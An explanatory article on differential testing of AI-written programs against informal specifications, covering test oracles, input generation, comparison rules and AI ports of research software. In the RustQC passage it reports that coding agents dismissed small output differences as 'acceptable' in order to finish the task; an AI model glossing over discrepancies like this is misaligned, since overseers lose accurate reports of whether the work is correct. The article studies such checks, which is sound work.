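# Differential testing of AI outputs against informal specifications

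## The problem of checking an output when the specification is informal

Differential testing checks software by running two or more comparable programs on the same inputs and looking for differences in their outputs. Each difference is a sign that at least one of the programs may be wrong. Software engineers developed the method for compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and researchers now apply it to programs written by large language models.

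A request to an AI model is usually an informal specification, which states in ordinary language what the output should do but leaves some cases open. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another expects [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that was repeated. A language model will typically write code for the first reading, so a user who meant the second gets a program that runs without errors but returns the wrong list.

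In software testing, an oracle is whoever or whatever decides whether an output is correct. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes the oracle problem as the problem of automatically determining whether a program's output is correct for a given input. A tester can have thousands of generated inputs without knowing what the outputs should be. The problem is much older than AI. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and found that the automation of oracles had lagged well behind the automation of test inputs.

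Requests in ordinary language make this worse. An exact description of the right output for every input would be close to a program already, and the user asked for a program because they had none. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) treats a program as correct if and only if it behaves as the user intended, and argues that nobody can formally guarantee this while the intention exists only in the user's mind. Asking the user to check the program often doesn't help either because, according to *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), most users cannot reliably verify code an AI system has written for them.

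Differential testing avoids the problem by comparing the outputs of two programs on the same input. Judging whether 2 is the right output requires knowing what somebody meant, but checking whether both programs return 2 does not. A computer can run that check millions of times, and a person then needs to look only at the inputs where the outputs differ.

### A request for the middle value

Suppose someone asks for a program to "return the middle value of a list of numbers". They mean the middle in order of size, and they have never thought about lists of even length, which have two middle values. Three versions come back (a version is one of several programs for the same specification):

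- Version A sorts the list and returns the middle number. If the length is even, it returns the average of the two middle numbers.
- Version B also sorts the list and returns the middle number. If the length is even, it returns the lower of the two middle numbers.
- Version C is version A with the sorting step missing. It goes straight to the middle position, and averages the two central numbers if the length is even.

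| Input | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| [1, 2, 3, 10] | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

On [3, 1, 2], versions A and B sort the list into [1, 2, 3] and return 2. Version C has a bug and returns 1, the number in the middle position of the unsorted list.

On [1, 2, 3, 10] the two middle numbers are 2 and 3. Versions A and C return 2.5, and version B returns 2. C's missing sorting step makes no difference here because the list is already in order. B differs from the other two, but it isn't wrong. Averaging the two middle numbers and taking the lower one are both ordinary conventions, and the outputs differ because the request doesn't specify which to use.

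In both cases, two programs return one number and the third returns another. A tester who let the majority decide would correctly reject C on the first list, but on the second would reject B and keep C. The tester can tell the two cases apart only by knowing what the user meant. Even rejecting C on the first list depends on this, since a user who wanted the number in the middle *position* would call C right and the other two wrong.

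Agreement between versions can also mislead. Versions A and C return the same number on every sorted list. Three different numbers can be ordered in six ways, and the median is in the middle position in two of them, so C is right a third of the time on random lists of this kind. The test result therefore depends heavily on which inputs the tester draws, and a run without any differences supports only a limited claim about reliability.

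### What an output can be compared with

A check can fail by rejecting a correct output, which is a false alarm, or by accepting a wrong one, which is a missed error. Barr and colleagues define both failures against an ideal oracle G, which always gives the right answer and which nobody has except in trivial cases. For a practical oracle D and an observed behaviour *a*, they call D sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), meaning that everything D accepts is right and there are no missed errors. They call D complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), meaning that D accepts everything that is right and there are no false alarms. Lahiri uses these words nearly the other way round, so "false alarm" and "missed error" are safer terms. For him, a sound specification rejects no valid program, and a complete one rejects the incorrect programs.

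How far a check can be trusted in either direction depends on what the tester compares the output with.

Sometimes the tester has a reference implementation, an existing program whose behaviour they take as correct. A match with the reference then confirms the output for that input, and a difference rejects it. Both verdicts are only as justified as the tester's trust in the reference. If version A were the reference, version B would fail on [1, 2, 3, 10]. That failure would be a false alarm if the user would accept either convention.

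Other versions of unknown quality are weaker evidence. A match does not prove that either program is right, because both may be wrong in the same way. A difference shows only that at least one program is wrong, not which one, and only for inputs that have a single right output. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, sample several programs from one prompt, run them on the same inputs and choose one from the larger group that behaves alike. They state the classical rule behind this approach, which is that when implementations of one specification produce different outputs, at least one of them must contain a bug. The rule is false for versions A and B on [1, 2, 3, 10]. He and colleagues allow that a deviating program may reflect a misinterpretation of the requirements, but B has not misinterpreted anything, because there is no requirement for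 even-length lists.

Instead of using a second program, the tester can check a property, a condition that every correct output must meet. This check can show that an output is wrong, but not that it is right. For example, the middle value must lie between the smallest and largest numbers in the list, but version C's wrong answer of 1 on [3, 1, 2] also meets this condition. A stricter property requires that at least half the numbers in the list are no larger than the output and at least half are no smaller. This catches C's error, since only one of the three numbers is no larger than 1. On [1, 2, 3, 10], the stricter property accepts both 2 and 2.5, so the gap in the request causes no false alarm, but it also accepts 2.9, which neither convention produces.

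Checks of this kind are partial oracles, which can reject some wrong outputs but cannot confirm a right one. In an example from the testing blog DevelopSense, a tester can reject 4.2 as the cosine of 72 without knowing the correct value, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. The blog argues that all oracles are fallible and that testers should use them to recognise problems, never to prove correctness. That seems the right default for an informal specification, even when the output is compared with that of a trusted program.

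A formal specification states the requirement in a notation that a machine can check. If it is complete enough, it can be used to both confirm and reject programs, and a proof can extend the verdict to every possible input, whereas testing covers finitely many. But the verdict only establishes whether the program fits the formal specification, which somebody had to translate from the request. The translator also had to decide how to handle the even-length list. If they chose the average, version B counts as an error because of that choice. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only oracle for the correctness of a specification.

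The user can confirm or reject an output and, unlike any other point of comparison, can also settle what the specification left open by deciding what they want. But people are slow and not very accurate. In a controlled study that Lahiri reports, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without a tool called TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they differ, and asks the developer whether a proposed output for such an input is right. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so the gain in everyday work could be quite different. Still, the design suits informal specifications because it uses the differences between programs to choose which questions to ask the user.

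### From untestable programs to C compilers

The term "test oracle" first appeared in work by William Howden in 1978, according to Barr and colleagues. In a 1981 definition quoted by DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output. Its possible forms included tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results, and informal descriptions of design and requirements. Unlike a table of values, an informal description has to be interpreted by a person, or now a language model, before it can be used to check an output.

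Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs for which no oracle seems possible, which she called non-testable. People write some of these programs precisely because they do not know the answer, so they have nothing to check the output against. She and Davis proposed a substitute called a pseudo-oracle, a second program that a different team writes independently, perhaps in another programming language. The tester then compares the outputs of the two programs, which is essentially differential testing.

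Random testing, in which a machine draws the test inputs by chance, made the idea practical on a large scale. A tester can work out the expected output for ten inputs by hand, but not for a million. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described how a group at the computer maker DIGITAL dealt with this for C compilers. A generator wrote random C programs, and each compiler under comparison received the same program. An analysis script saved the tests in which the compiler under test crashed or ran forever, and those in which all the compiled programs finished but with different outputs. It discarded tests in which everything matched. Further scripts shortened each saved test by deleting statements and simplifying expressions for as long as the failure persisted, typically cutting a program of 500 to 600 lines down to a few. A person looked at a test only after it had been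 shortened, so the method used, in McKeeman's words, "many computer cycles instead of human effort".

The system exposed new bugs in C compilers every day it was used at DIGITAL, most of them in the compilers used for comparison. One compiler rejected the valid expression 1 == 1 == 1 as a syntax error, and another crashed on the number 1E1000. McKeeman called a difference between compilers a candidate for a bug-exposing test, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler and two correct compilers can differ. He also wrote that if competing compilers were ranked by how often the others outvoted them, the developers of a losing compiler could either fix their bugs or prove the majority wrong.

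The best-known results came thirteen years later, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), which introduced a random generator of C programs called Csmith. Each generated program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its global variables, so two compilers can be compared by checking whether their numbers match. Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid input and also silently produced wrong code. For example, one widely distributed build of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

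Differential testing of AI-written programs can't be expected to be as reliable as Csmith's testing of compilers, because Csmith relied on two conditions that an informal request does not meet. The first is a specification that identifies its gaps. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as letting a signed integer overflow, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function. Most of Csmith's complexity went into generating programs whose output depends on none of these. Each generated program therefore has a single meaning, at least among compilers that treat integers alike, so a difference between two such compilers' results reveals a bug. A tester of the middle-value programs could do the same by using only lists of odd length. But they would first have to notice that the request leaves the middle of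 an even-length list undefined, and quite possibly they would notice this through the difference between A and B.

The second condition is that the programs fail independently. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a generated program, which they attribute to how differently compilers represent programs internally. They acknowledge that their method would not have detected an error if every compiler had produced the same wrong output. GCC and LLVM are the work of separate teams over many years, whereas three answers to one prompt from one language model are much less clearly unrelated.

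## Generating inputs that reveal differences

A difference between two programs stays hidden until a tester runs an input that exposes it. In the middle-value example, random lists of three numbers soon expose version C's missing sort, but no list of odd length can distinguish version A from version B.

Wherever the inputs come from, testing two programs P and Q usually follows the same loop:

```
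repeat until the time runs out:
    draw an input x
    if x is not valid, start again
    run P and Q on x and normalise both results
    if the results differ:
        run both programs on x again
        if either result has changed, discard x and start again
        while P and Q also differ on some smaller valid input y:
            replace x with y
        save x for a person to inspect
```

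*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) counts a behavioural difference between two versions of a program if their outputs differ, if only one of them stops with an error, or if both stop with errors of different types. Normalising outputs removes differences that don't matter. For example, on the list [2, 2], version A might print the average as 2.0 and version B as 2, which a comparison of the raw text would report as a difference. Hu and colleagues strip out details such as timestamps. They also run every test twice and discard it if either version's result changes between runs.

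The last step, shrinking, replaces a failing input with a smaller one on which the programs still differ, as McKeeman's scripts did with C programs. For example, given the list [48, 7, 91, 3, 60], version A returns 48 and version C returns 91. The shrinker deletes 48, runs both programs again, and keeps the shorter list because the outputs still differ. It then deletes 7, leaving [91, 3, 60], and stops deleting there because A and C always agree on lists of one or two numbers. Repeatedly lowering the remaining numbers gives [1, 0, 1], for which A returns 1 and C returns 0. The missing sort is much easier to spot with this list than with the original.

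Shrinking can also replace one difference with another. If the tester compares B with C on the same five numbers, the deletions can continue down to [3, 60], where B returns 3 and C returns 31.5. The original difference came from C's missing sort, but this one comes from the two conventions for lists of even length. The shrunken input no longer reveals the bug, so it makes sense to keep the original input as well.

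### Which inputs are valid

An input is valid if the request covers it. An empty list has no middle value, so if one version crashes on it and another returns 0, the difference doesn't matter. A list of even length is valid because the user would certainly want the program to handle it, even though the request doesn't specify how.

An informal specification rarely states which inputs it covers. "A list of numbers" could include the empty list, so somebody has to decide whether to test it. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) made such decisions by hand while extending HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python tasks described in ordinary language. For 83 of the tasks, they added explicit conditions on the input, such as n > 0. Their system, EvalPlus, discards any generated input that breaks a condition.

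Tests with invalid inputs can reject correct programs. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) checked several sets of tests for programming competitions against the official verdicts on human submissions. The tests in one widely used dataset, CodeContests, rejected 46.3% of the correct submissions and accepted 7.7% of the incorrect ones. The paper reports that invalid inputs often cause such false rejections. CodeContests got many of its tests by randomly altering existing ones, and *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can make inputs invalid. Some problems ask for an ordering of the points in a graph, which exists only if the graph has no cycles. A random alteration can easily add a cycle, which leaves the problem with no correct answer.

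Both teams have a language model write a validator, a program that accepts or rejects inputs. Because the validator can be wrong, Zhou and colleagues have the model write 40 test inputs for it, 10 valid and 30 only just invalid. The model then writes three validators, and the team uses the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes a similar check, in which a model looks for invalid inputs that the validator accepts and tricky valid ones that it rejects. Wang and colleagues run the validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which can reveal that it is too strict, but they have no automatic way to notice a constraint that the model overlooked when reading the problem. Zhou and colleagues' 40 inputs may well miss the same constraint, because the same model writes them.

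And these are problems that state their constraints explicitly. With an ordinary request, the model has to guess many of them.

Inferring an input's validity from how the programs behave can hide bugs. If an input crashes the program, the method in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) gives a language model some chances to repair the input, then treats it as invalid if the crash persists. The paper notes that this may exclude valid and relevant inputs, since the program could be at fault. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) adds a consensus check to its validators, which discards an input if more than 5% of the results are inconsistent. This is reasonable if nearly all the programs are correct, because a disagreement then probably comes from a bad input. With untested AI-written programs, the same rule would discard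 the inputs that reveal the differences the tester is looking for, including the one between A and B.

A safer option is to run the doubtful inputs but report the resulting differences separately. Real programs receive empty lists, for example, and a user who never mentioned them may still care whether the program crashes or returns 0.

### Random inputs, mutation and coverage

Uniform random sampling needs only the input's type and a range of values, and it can produce as many inputs as the tester has time to run. The range strongly affects which differences it misses. In Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list, the two readings differ only if the list contains a repeated number. If the tester draws five numbers between one and a million, only about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat, so most test runs will show no difference between the readings. If the numbers lie between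 1 and 10, about 70% of lists contain a repeat. Random sampling also rarely produces inputs with a required structure. For example, six random letters form a palindrome about once in 17,576 attempts.

Mutation makes small changes to valid inputs. In EvalPlus, ChatGPT receives a task's reference solution and some existing tests, and writes about 30 seed inputs. A program then alters these according to their data type. It can raise or lower a number by 1; remove, repeat or replace an item in a list; or cut or repeat part of a string. Each altered input that meets the task's conditions becomes a seed for further changes. This takes much less computation than asking a model for every input, and the results mostly keep the right structure. But they tend to resemble the seeds, so mutation may never produce inputs that are very different from all of them.

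In 2023 Liu and colleagues added inputs to the HumanEval benchmark, raising the average number of tests per task from fewer than ten to about 764. The share of tasks that GPT-4 solved with a single attempt fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the expanded tests. One task was to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the list to a set, which doesn't preserve order, but it still passed the original tests.

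These models are long out of date, but Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions by comparing them with solutions they wrote themselves. One of the defective solutions rejected 31 December 1999 as a date because it was missing a pair of brackets.

Coverage-guided fuzzing adds feedback to mutation. The fuzzer records which parts of the program each input executes and keeps inputs that reach new code for further mutation. This helps find faults behind rare conditions, but it helps much less when the faulty code runs all the time and is only sometimes wrong. Running version C on [1, 2, 3] executes all its code for lists of odd length, and C returns the right answer because the list is already sorted. The fault is a missing sort, and coverage measures can't show that a test missed code that doesn't exist.

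A side experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that this weakness matters in practice. They cut their tests to about 11 per task while still covering every branch of the reference solution that the full set had covered. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on the smaller set, regaining about four fifths of the points it had lost on the full set. When they instead picked tests that had caught wrong programs from other models, about 14 per task lowered GPT-4's score to 78.7%. A real fuzzer would keep more inputs than the minimum needed for coverage, and it could also measure coverage of the program under test, not just the reference. Even so, full branch coverage looks like weak evidence that two programs agree.

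### Having a language model write the generator

A language model can read the request, so it can produce inputs with the right structure and anticipate likely mistakes. But *rStar-Coder* (2025) reports that values a model writes directly are often hallucinated, and Wang and colleagues point out that no model can write out a graph with a million points. In both projects, the model instead writes a program that generates the inputs.

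Wang and colleagues have the model list a problem's constraints and the mistakes contestants might make, then write a generator with settings for input size and type. The model also writes about 20 commands that run the generator with different settings. If the validator rejects an input, the model receives the reason and revises the generator. Changing the random seed then produces more inputs with almost no extra work.

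Zhou and colleagues combine three kinds of input:

- every possible small input
- large random and extreme inputs, such as numbers that overflow
- inputs designed to make inefficient programs run out of time

Testing only small inputs can reveal a lot. There are just 340 lists of one to four integers from 1 to 4, and they expose both C's bug and the difference between A and B. But the three kinds of input catch many of the same errors. On 720 recent competition problems, the full set of tests accepted 1.3% of incorrect programs. Leaving out the small inputs raised this to 1.7%, and leaving out the random and extreme ones raised it to 1.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points.

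An input generator written by a model mainly misses inputs that the model's reading of the specification wrongly excludes. If the model takes "numbers" to mean positive whole numbers, its generator will never produce −3 or 2.5, and a validator written by the same model may reject them too.

### Searching for an input that separates two programs

A more direct approach is to show the model both programs. *Mokav* (Etemadi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) starts with an example input for which the two programs give the same output. It runs both programs on this input and looks for a variable that takes a value in one program that it never takes in the other. The language model then receives both programs, a description of each, the example with its output, and any such variable value, and proposes ten inputs. If none of them makes the outputs differ, Mokav runs the programs again on the first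 of the ten to collect the same information, adds it to the prompt, and prompts the model again, for up to ten rounds.

In one case, two programs had to decide whether any three of four sticks form a triangle, a flat "segment" or neither. Both printed "TRIANGLE" for the example input, 4 2 1 3. Mokav found the input 5 2 1 3, on which one program printed "SEGMENT" and the other "SIGMENT".

Etemadi and colleagues tested Mokav on 1,535 pairs of Python programs from the competition site Codeforces. Each pair was one contestant's last wrong answer and first accepted answer to the same problem. With GPT-3.5 as the model, Mokav found a separating input for 81.7% of the pairs, 58.9% of them in the first round. A simpler method, which showed the model only one of the programs and asked for 100 inputs at once, found one for 37.3%. Pynguin, a conventional tool that evolves tests to cover a program's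 code, found one for 4.9%.

The example input mattered most. Removing it, along with the execution data that depends on it, lowered Mokav's success rate to 26.3%, mainly because the prompt no longer showed what kind of input the programs take. Removing only the execution data, the feature named in the paper's subtitle, lowered the rate to 79.4%. Five repeat runs of the full system ranged from 80.1% to 81.7%, so the execution data seems to add little.

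A stronger model, GPT-4o, raised the success rate to 85.5%. It was the only model to separate two programs that differed in whether a condition included the number 50. Separating them required a string of exactly 50 characters. For 178 pairs, no configuration succeeded, usually because the input required precise arithmetic. In one of these pairs, the only difference was that one program used ordinary division with rounding and the other used whole-number division. For positive numbers, the two methods give different results only when the numbers are so large that the computer loses digits.

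Every pair in this dataset was known to differ. A tester with two new programs doesn't know whether they differ, so if ten rounds find nothing, the programs may be equivalent or the search may have failed. A failed search is more likely with longer programs. *Mokav* reports a success rate of 96% for the shortest tenth of the pairs and 72% for the longest tenth, and even the longest tenth had a median of only about 800 tokens for both programs together.

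DiffTestGen, the tool by Hu and colleagues, works on whole software projects. It compares a project before and after a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The changed function is often internal, so a test can reach it only through other functions. DiffTestGen traces the calls backwards until it finds functions that users can call, and gives the model their documentation. After running the first tests, it measures what Hu and colleagues call union coverage:

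union coverage = (changed lines executed in the old version + changed lines executed in the new version) / (all changed lines in the old version + all changed lines in the new version)

If some changed lines still haven't been executed, DiffTestGen marks them in the code, adds the earlier test that came closest to reaching them, and has the model try again.

Using GPT-5 mini, DiffTestGen exposed differences in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from four Python projects. On the larger of the two datasets, it exposed differences in 350 of 439 pull requests, compared with 251 for the earlier tool Testora. Testora reached only 277 when given a larger budget, with which it generated over four times as many tests as DiffTestGen. Adding only the information about how to call the changed code raised Testora's total from 251 to 330, while adding only the coverage feedback raised it to 261. As with Mokav,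 most of the gain came from telling the model what a usable input looks like.

Very few of these differences were bugs. Hu and colleagues examined the 70 pull requests for which only DiffTestGen had found a difference. They had a language model compare a sample of the differences with the developers' descriptions of their changes, and it flagged seven pull requests as likely mistakes. Manual inspection confirmed five. Nobody inspected the other 63 by hand, so the true number could be higher, but most changes to a program are meant to change what it does. Nobody intends two AI-written programs for the same request to differ, so a larger share of their differences may well come from errors in the programs or gaps in the request.

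### Deriving tests from written standards

A long specification can itself be a source of test inputs. *DiffSpec* (Rao, Gilbert and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to eBPF, which lets users run small programs inside an operating system's kernel, and to WebAssembly, a portable program format used by browsers and servers. Each has several implementations and a standard written in ordinary language.

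For eBPF, DiffSpec had GPT-4 extract 34 instructions and the rules for each one from the standard. The model then found the code for each instruction in each implementation and listed the differences. It also sorted 55 past bug reports into categories, such as errors in shift operations. For every combination of a code difference and a bug category, the model described ten tests that might produce different behaviour. It then turned each description into an executable test, using human-written example tests and a set of expert guidelines.

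About 57% of the eBPF tests DiffSpec generated were valid. Rao and colleagues report 359 differentiating tests in their abstract but 219 in their detailed results. A plain prompt with the whole standard and three example tests produced 5. Prompts with bug categories but no code differences produced 51, and prompts with code differences but no bug categories produced 24. Some of DiffSpec's advantage probably comes from generating more tests, since it requests ten for every combination and the counts aren't adjusted for that.

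The differences led to at least four confirmed bugs according to the abstract, or at least three according to another passage. In one test, a value loaded from memory should have been 0. The Windows runtime and a third runtime, uBPF, returned 0, but the Linux runtime returned a long number that turned out to be leaked kernel memory.

Rao and colleagues tested WebAssembly validators, which check a program before it runs. They found 279 differentiating tests and two confirmed bugs, which the developers have fixed. Both bugs were in Wizard Engine, which differed from the reference validator on only 6 tests. Wasmtime differed from the reference on 256 tests, and these led to no confirmed bugs. The number of differentiating tests is a poor guide to the number of bugs because many tests can expose the same difference, and some differences were expected because the implementations interpret certain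 test instructions differently.

### Finding bugs or representing real use

Most of these methods favour inputs that are likely to reveal problems, so they find more bugs per run. But the share of failing tests then no longer indicates how often the program would fail in use. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 27.8% of DiffTestGen's tests exposed a difference, compared with 13.6% for Testora with the larger budget. Both tools tested the same code changes, so the gap reflects how they chose inputs, and neither figure estimates how often a user would notice a change.

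The two programs that differ only on strings of exactly 50 characters will behave identically for a user whose strings never exceed 20 characters, but they will differ every time if the user's software pads every string to 50. Mokav would find the same input in both situations.

Inputs drawn from the usage distribution (the probabilities with which inputs occur in real use) are mostly ordinary, and a fault that affects one real input in a million takes about a million draws to appear. A tester who has the resources should probably run both these and directed inputs, and keep the results separate. The directed inputs are for finding things to fix, and only the sample from real use can support an estimate of how often the program fails.

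## Comparing an AI-written program with a reference implementation

Differential testing works best when an AI system is porting an older program to another language, speeding it up or rebuilding it. The older program is the reference implementation, and running it gives the expected output for any valid input.

A reference also determines what the program should do in cases the request doesn't mention. If the owner of version A of the middle-value program asks for a faster copy, the copy must average the two middle numbers of an even-length list because A does. Version B is therefore wrong, and the owner doesn't have to think about even-length lists to get the right program.

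In *Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models*, Eniser, Wüstholz and Christakis (2023) write this requirement as a property that a machine can check: if the original program and its translation both compile, they must return the same values for the same inputs. Using 38 properties of this and other kinds, they found thousands of violations in four translation models of the time. They note that some failures are unavoidable, for example when a program calls a library function that has no counterpart in the new language.

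"Port this program to Rust" is still an informal specification. The old program's behaviour includes the wording of its error messages, the order of its results, the last decimal place of every number, its speed and its bugs. The owner probably cares about only some of these, and the request doesn't specify which. The tester has to decide by choosing a comparison rule, which determines when two outputs count as the same.

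### Choosing a comparison rule

Under the strictest rule, the new program passes only if its output matches the old program's byte for byte. This rule takes no judgement to apply and catches any error that changes the output on a tested input. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, 2026), a field report from OpenAI and outside researchers, presents eight case studies of AI agents working on research software. In one, an agent cut the running time of HI.SIM, a simulator of DNA sequencing data, by about 31% without changing a byte of its output.

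Exact matching raises false alarms when outputs can differ harmlessly. A computer that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gets 0.6000000000000001, but 0.6 if it adds the last two first. A rewrite that adds numbers in a different order to save time could fail on a large share of inputs without doing anything a user would call wrong.

For numbers, testers therefore often allow a tolerance. A common rule accepts the new value if

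|new − old| ≤ a + b × |old|

where *a* is an absolute allowance and *b* a relative one. The relative part allows larger differences between larger numbers, and the absolute part prevents false alarms near zero. If *a* is too large, the check ignores errors in small values. With *a* = 0.01, a probability of 0.009 passes as a match for 0.001, although it is nine times as large. With *a* = 0.5, version B passes as a copy of A on [1, 2, 3, 10].

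Two AI agents moved MHCflurry, a model that predicts which protein fragments immune cells can detect, from one machine-learning library to another. The new code loaded the old trained weights unchanged, so both versions should have computed the same predictions. The developers compared them on 315 combinations of inputs, using tolerances to allow for small numerical differences. The recurring problem was networks that looked identical but behaved differently, for instance because the two libraries had different default settings for the edges of the data. A tight tolerance can separate such errors from rounding differences if the errors are much larger.

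It makes sense to fix the tolerance before seeing the differences, and not to leave that choice to the agent that wrote the code. Philip Ewels led the RustQC project, which combined 15 quality-control tools for RNA data in one program. He reports that the agents nearly always noticed small numerical and formatting differences, but called them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" to finish the task. He relied on a separate set of automated comparisons that flagged any change in a value, column, header or filename.

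If the order of results doesn't matter, the tester can sort both outputs before comparing them. But that comparison would also have accepted ChatGPT's HumanEval program that returned its results unsorted. Converting both outputs to sets is an even looser check because sets drop repeats. In Lahiri's example, a program that was supposed to remove duplicates could return the list unchanged and still match a reference that keeps one copy of each number.

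Random outputs are harder to compare. With the same seed, both programs draw the same random numbers only if they use the same generator and draw in the same order. If the AI-written program draws one extra number early on, everything after it may differ. Testers can instead compare statistics over many runs, but this check can be far too loose. For example, comparing averages would not distinguish a fair die from a program that always returns 3.5.

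Researchers accepted a Rust rewrite of bayesm, a package for Bayesian statistics, because its average estimates agreed with the original's within a tolerance set in advance. AI agents then added newer sampling methods, whose first versions gave plausible overall results but were wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, an agent had inverted a control parameter in one method, and a separate bug got past the agreement tests. The researchers found that bug by generating thousands of datasets from known parameter values and checking where each true value ranked among the program's samples. A correct sampler produces evenly spread ranks, but these were lopsided.

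Times and dates cause similar trouble. A tester who deletes everything that looks like a date won't notice when a program prints the wrong date. It is safer to run the reference program twice on the same input and ignore only the parts of the output that change. Where possible, the tester can also give both programs the same fixed clock.

Comparing the structure of two programs does not reliably show whether they behave the same way. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* describes how the security firm Intezer used AI agents to rebuild a piece of malware's source code from its compiled form. A structural comparison scored the copy as 92.8% similar to the original. The researchers called this "a statement about shape" and checked behaviour separately. Replacing `>=` with `>` would hardly change such a score but could change the program's output.

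### Programs rebuilt without their source code

*MirrorCode* is a benchmark that uses exact comparison on whole programs. The research institute Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The task is to rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools and programming language interpreters.

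The AI model gets the program's documentation and some example tests. It can also run the original program with any arguments and see the output, so it can do its own differential testing as it works. It has no internet access.

To score an attempt, Epoch AI copies the finished code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, then runs hundreds or thousands of tests. The new program's printed output, including error messages, must be identical to the original's, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes every test. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the model, so it can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table.

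The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports solve rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, and none solved any of the largest. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. These scores date from around the benchmark's launch, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in June, so they probably understate what the newest models can do. Epoch AI's running leaderboard isn't directly comparable because it leaves out the small programs and allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt.

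A program can pass 90% of a task's tests and still fail the task, because solving it requires passing every test. Suppose a rebuilt program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each test, independently of the others. It would have about a 74% chance of passing all the tests in a suite of 300, but only about a 14% chance in a suite of 2,000. So programs of equal quality are less likely to solve tasks that have more tests.

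Epoch AI's leading example falls just short of the threshold. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for editing date annotations. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, which seems fair except for users who depend on that command.

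A pass rate of 90% is much harder to interpret, because the failures might all involve one obscure option or might involve a command that every user needs. The tests also aren't a representative sample of real use, since they come from the original programs' test suites, real-world data and AI-assisted generation.

The programs are open source, so the models may also have seen their source code in training. Epoch AI found that models solved some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they did seem to have memorised, but it can't rule out that memorisation helped. That possibility makes the solve rates weaker evidence of how models would do on unfamiliar software. It doesn't affect the test of whether a particular rebuilt program matches its original, which works the same way wherever the code came from.

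### The reads on which two aligners differ

The largest port in the field report is rustar-aligner, a Rust version of STAR. STAR takes short stretches of RNA sequence, called reads, and finds where in the genome each one came from. It has at least 20,000 lines of C and C++, and many research workflows depend on it, but it no longer seems to be actively maintained.

The contributors ran both programs on 10,000 yeast reads. For each read they compared five fields:

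- its position in the genome
- how its letters line up with the genome at that position
- a score for how confident the program is in the match
- the number of places where the read fits
- whether the two reads of a pair fit together properly

When a read fits several places equally well, STAR chooses the main one at random, so the contributors excluded these ties. The two programs then agreed on 99.815% of reads sequenced from one end and 99.883% of reads sequenced in pairs. Each program found a place for every read that the other placed.

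The remaining differences come to about 19 reads in 10,000 for the first kind of data and 12 in 10,000 for the second. The confidence scores and the number of places never differed, so the disagreements must involve the position, the alignment or the pairing. Li and colleagues don't give the causes, which could be bugs in the rewrite, random choices that the filter missed, or reads on which STAR is wrong.

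The effect of these disagreements depends on how many there are in a real dataset and which genes they affect. The RustQC team tested its program on a human dataset of 186 million paired reads. At the rate found in yeast, the two aligners would disagree on more than 200,000 of them. The true figure could be quite different, because human genes contain far more introns, which make RNA reads hard to place. The affected reads would hardly change a researcher's results if they were spread over thousands of genes, but they could produce a false finding about a single gene if most of them came from it.

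Some of the errors that mattered most were outside the five fields. The contributors also ran rustar-aligner inside a standard RNA analysis workflow and found that it miscounted unmapped reads and left out information about paired reads that a later program needed to estimate gene activity. It also added 33 to values in the sequencing-quality field, which doubled the reported average. This error must have affected a large share of the reads, but it didn't lower the 99.8% agreement rate because that rate doesn't include the quality field.

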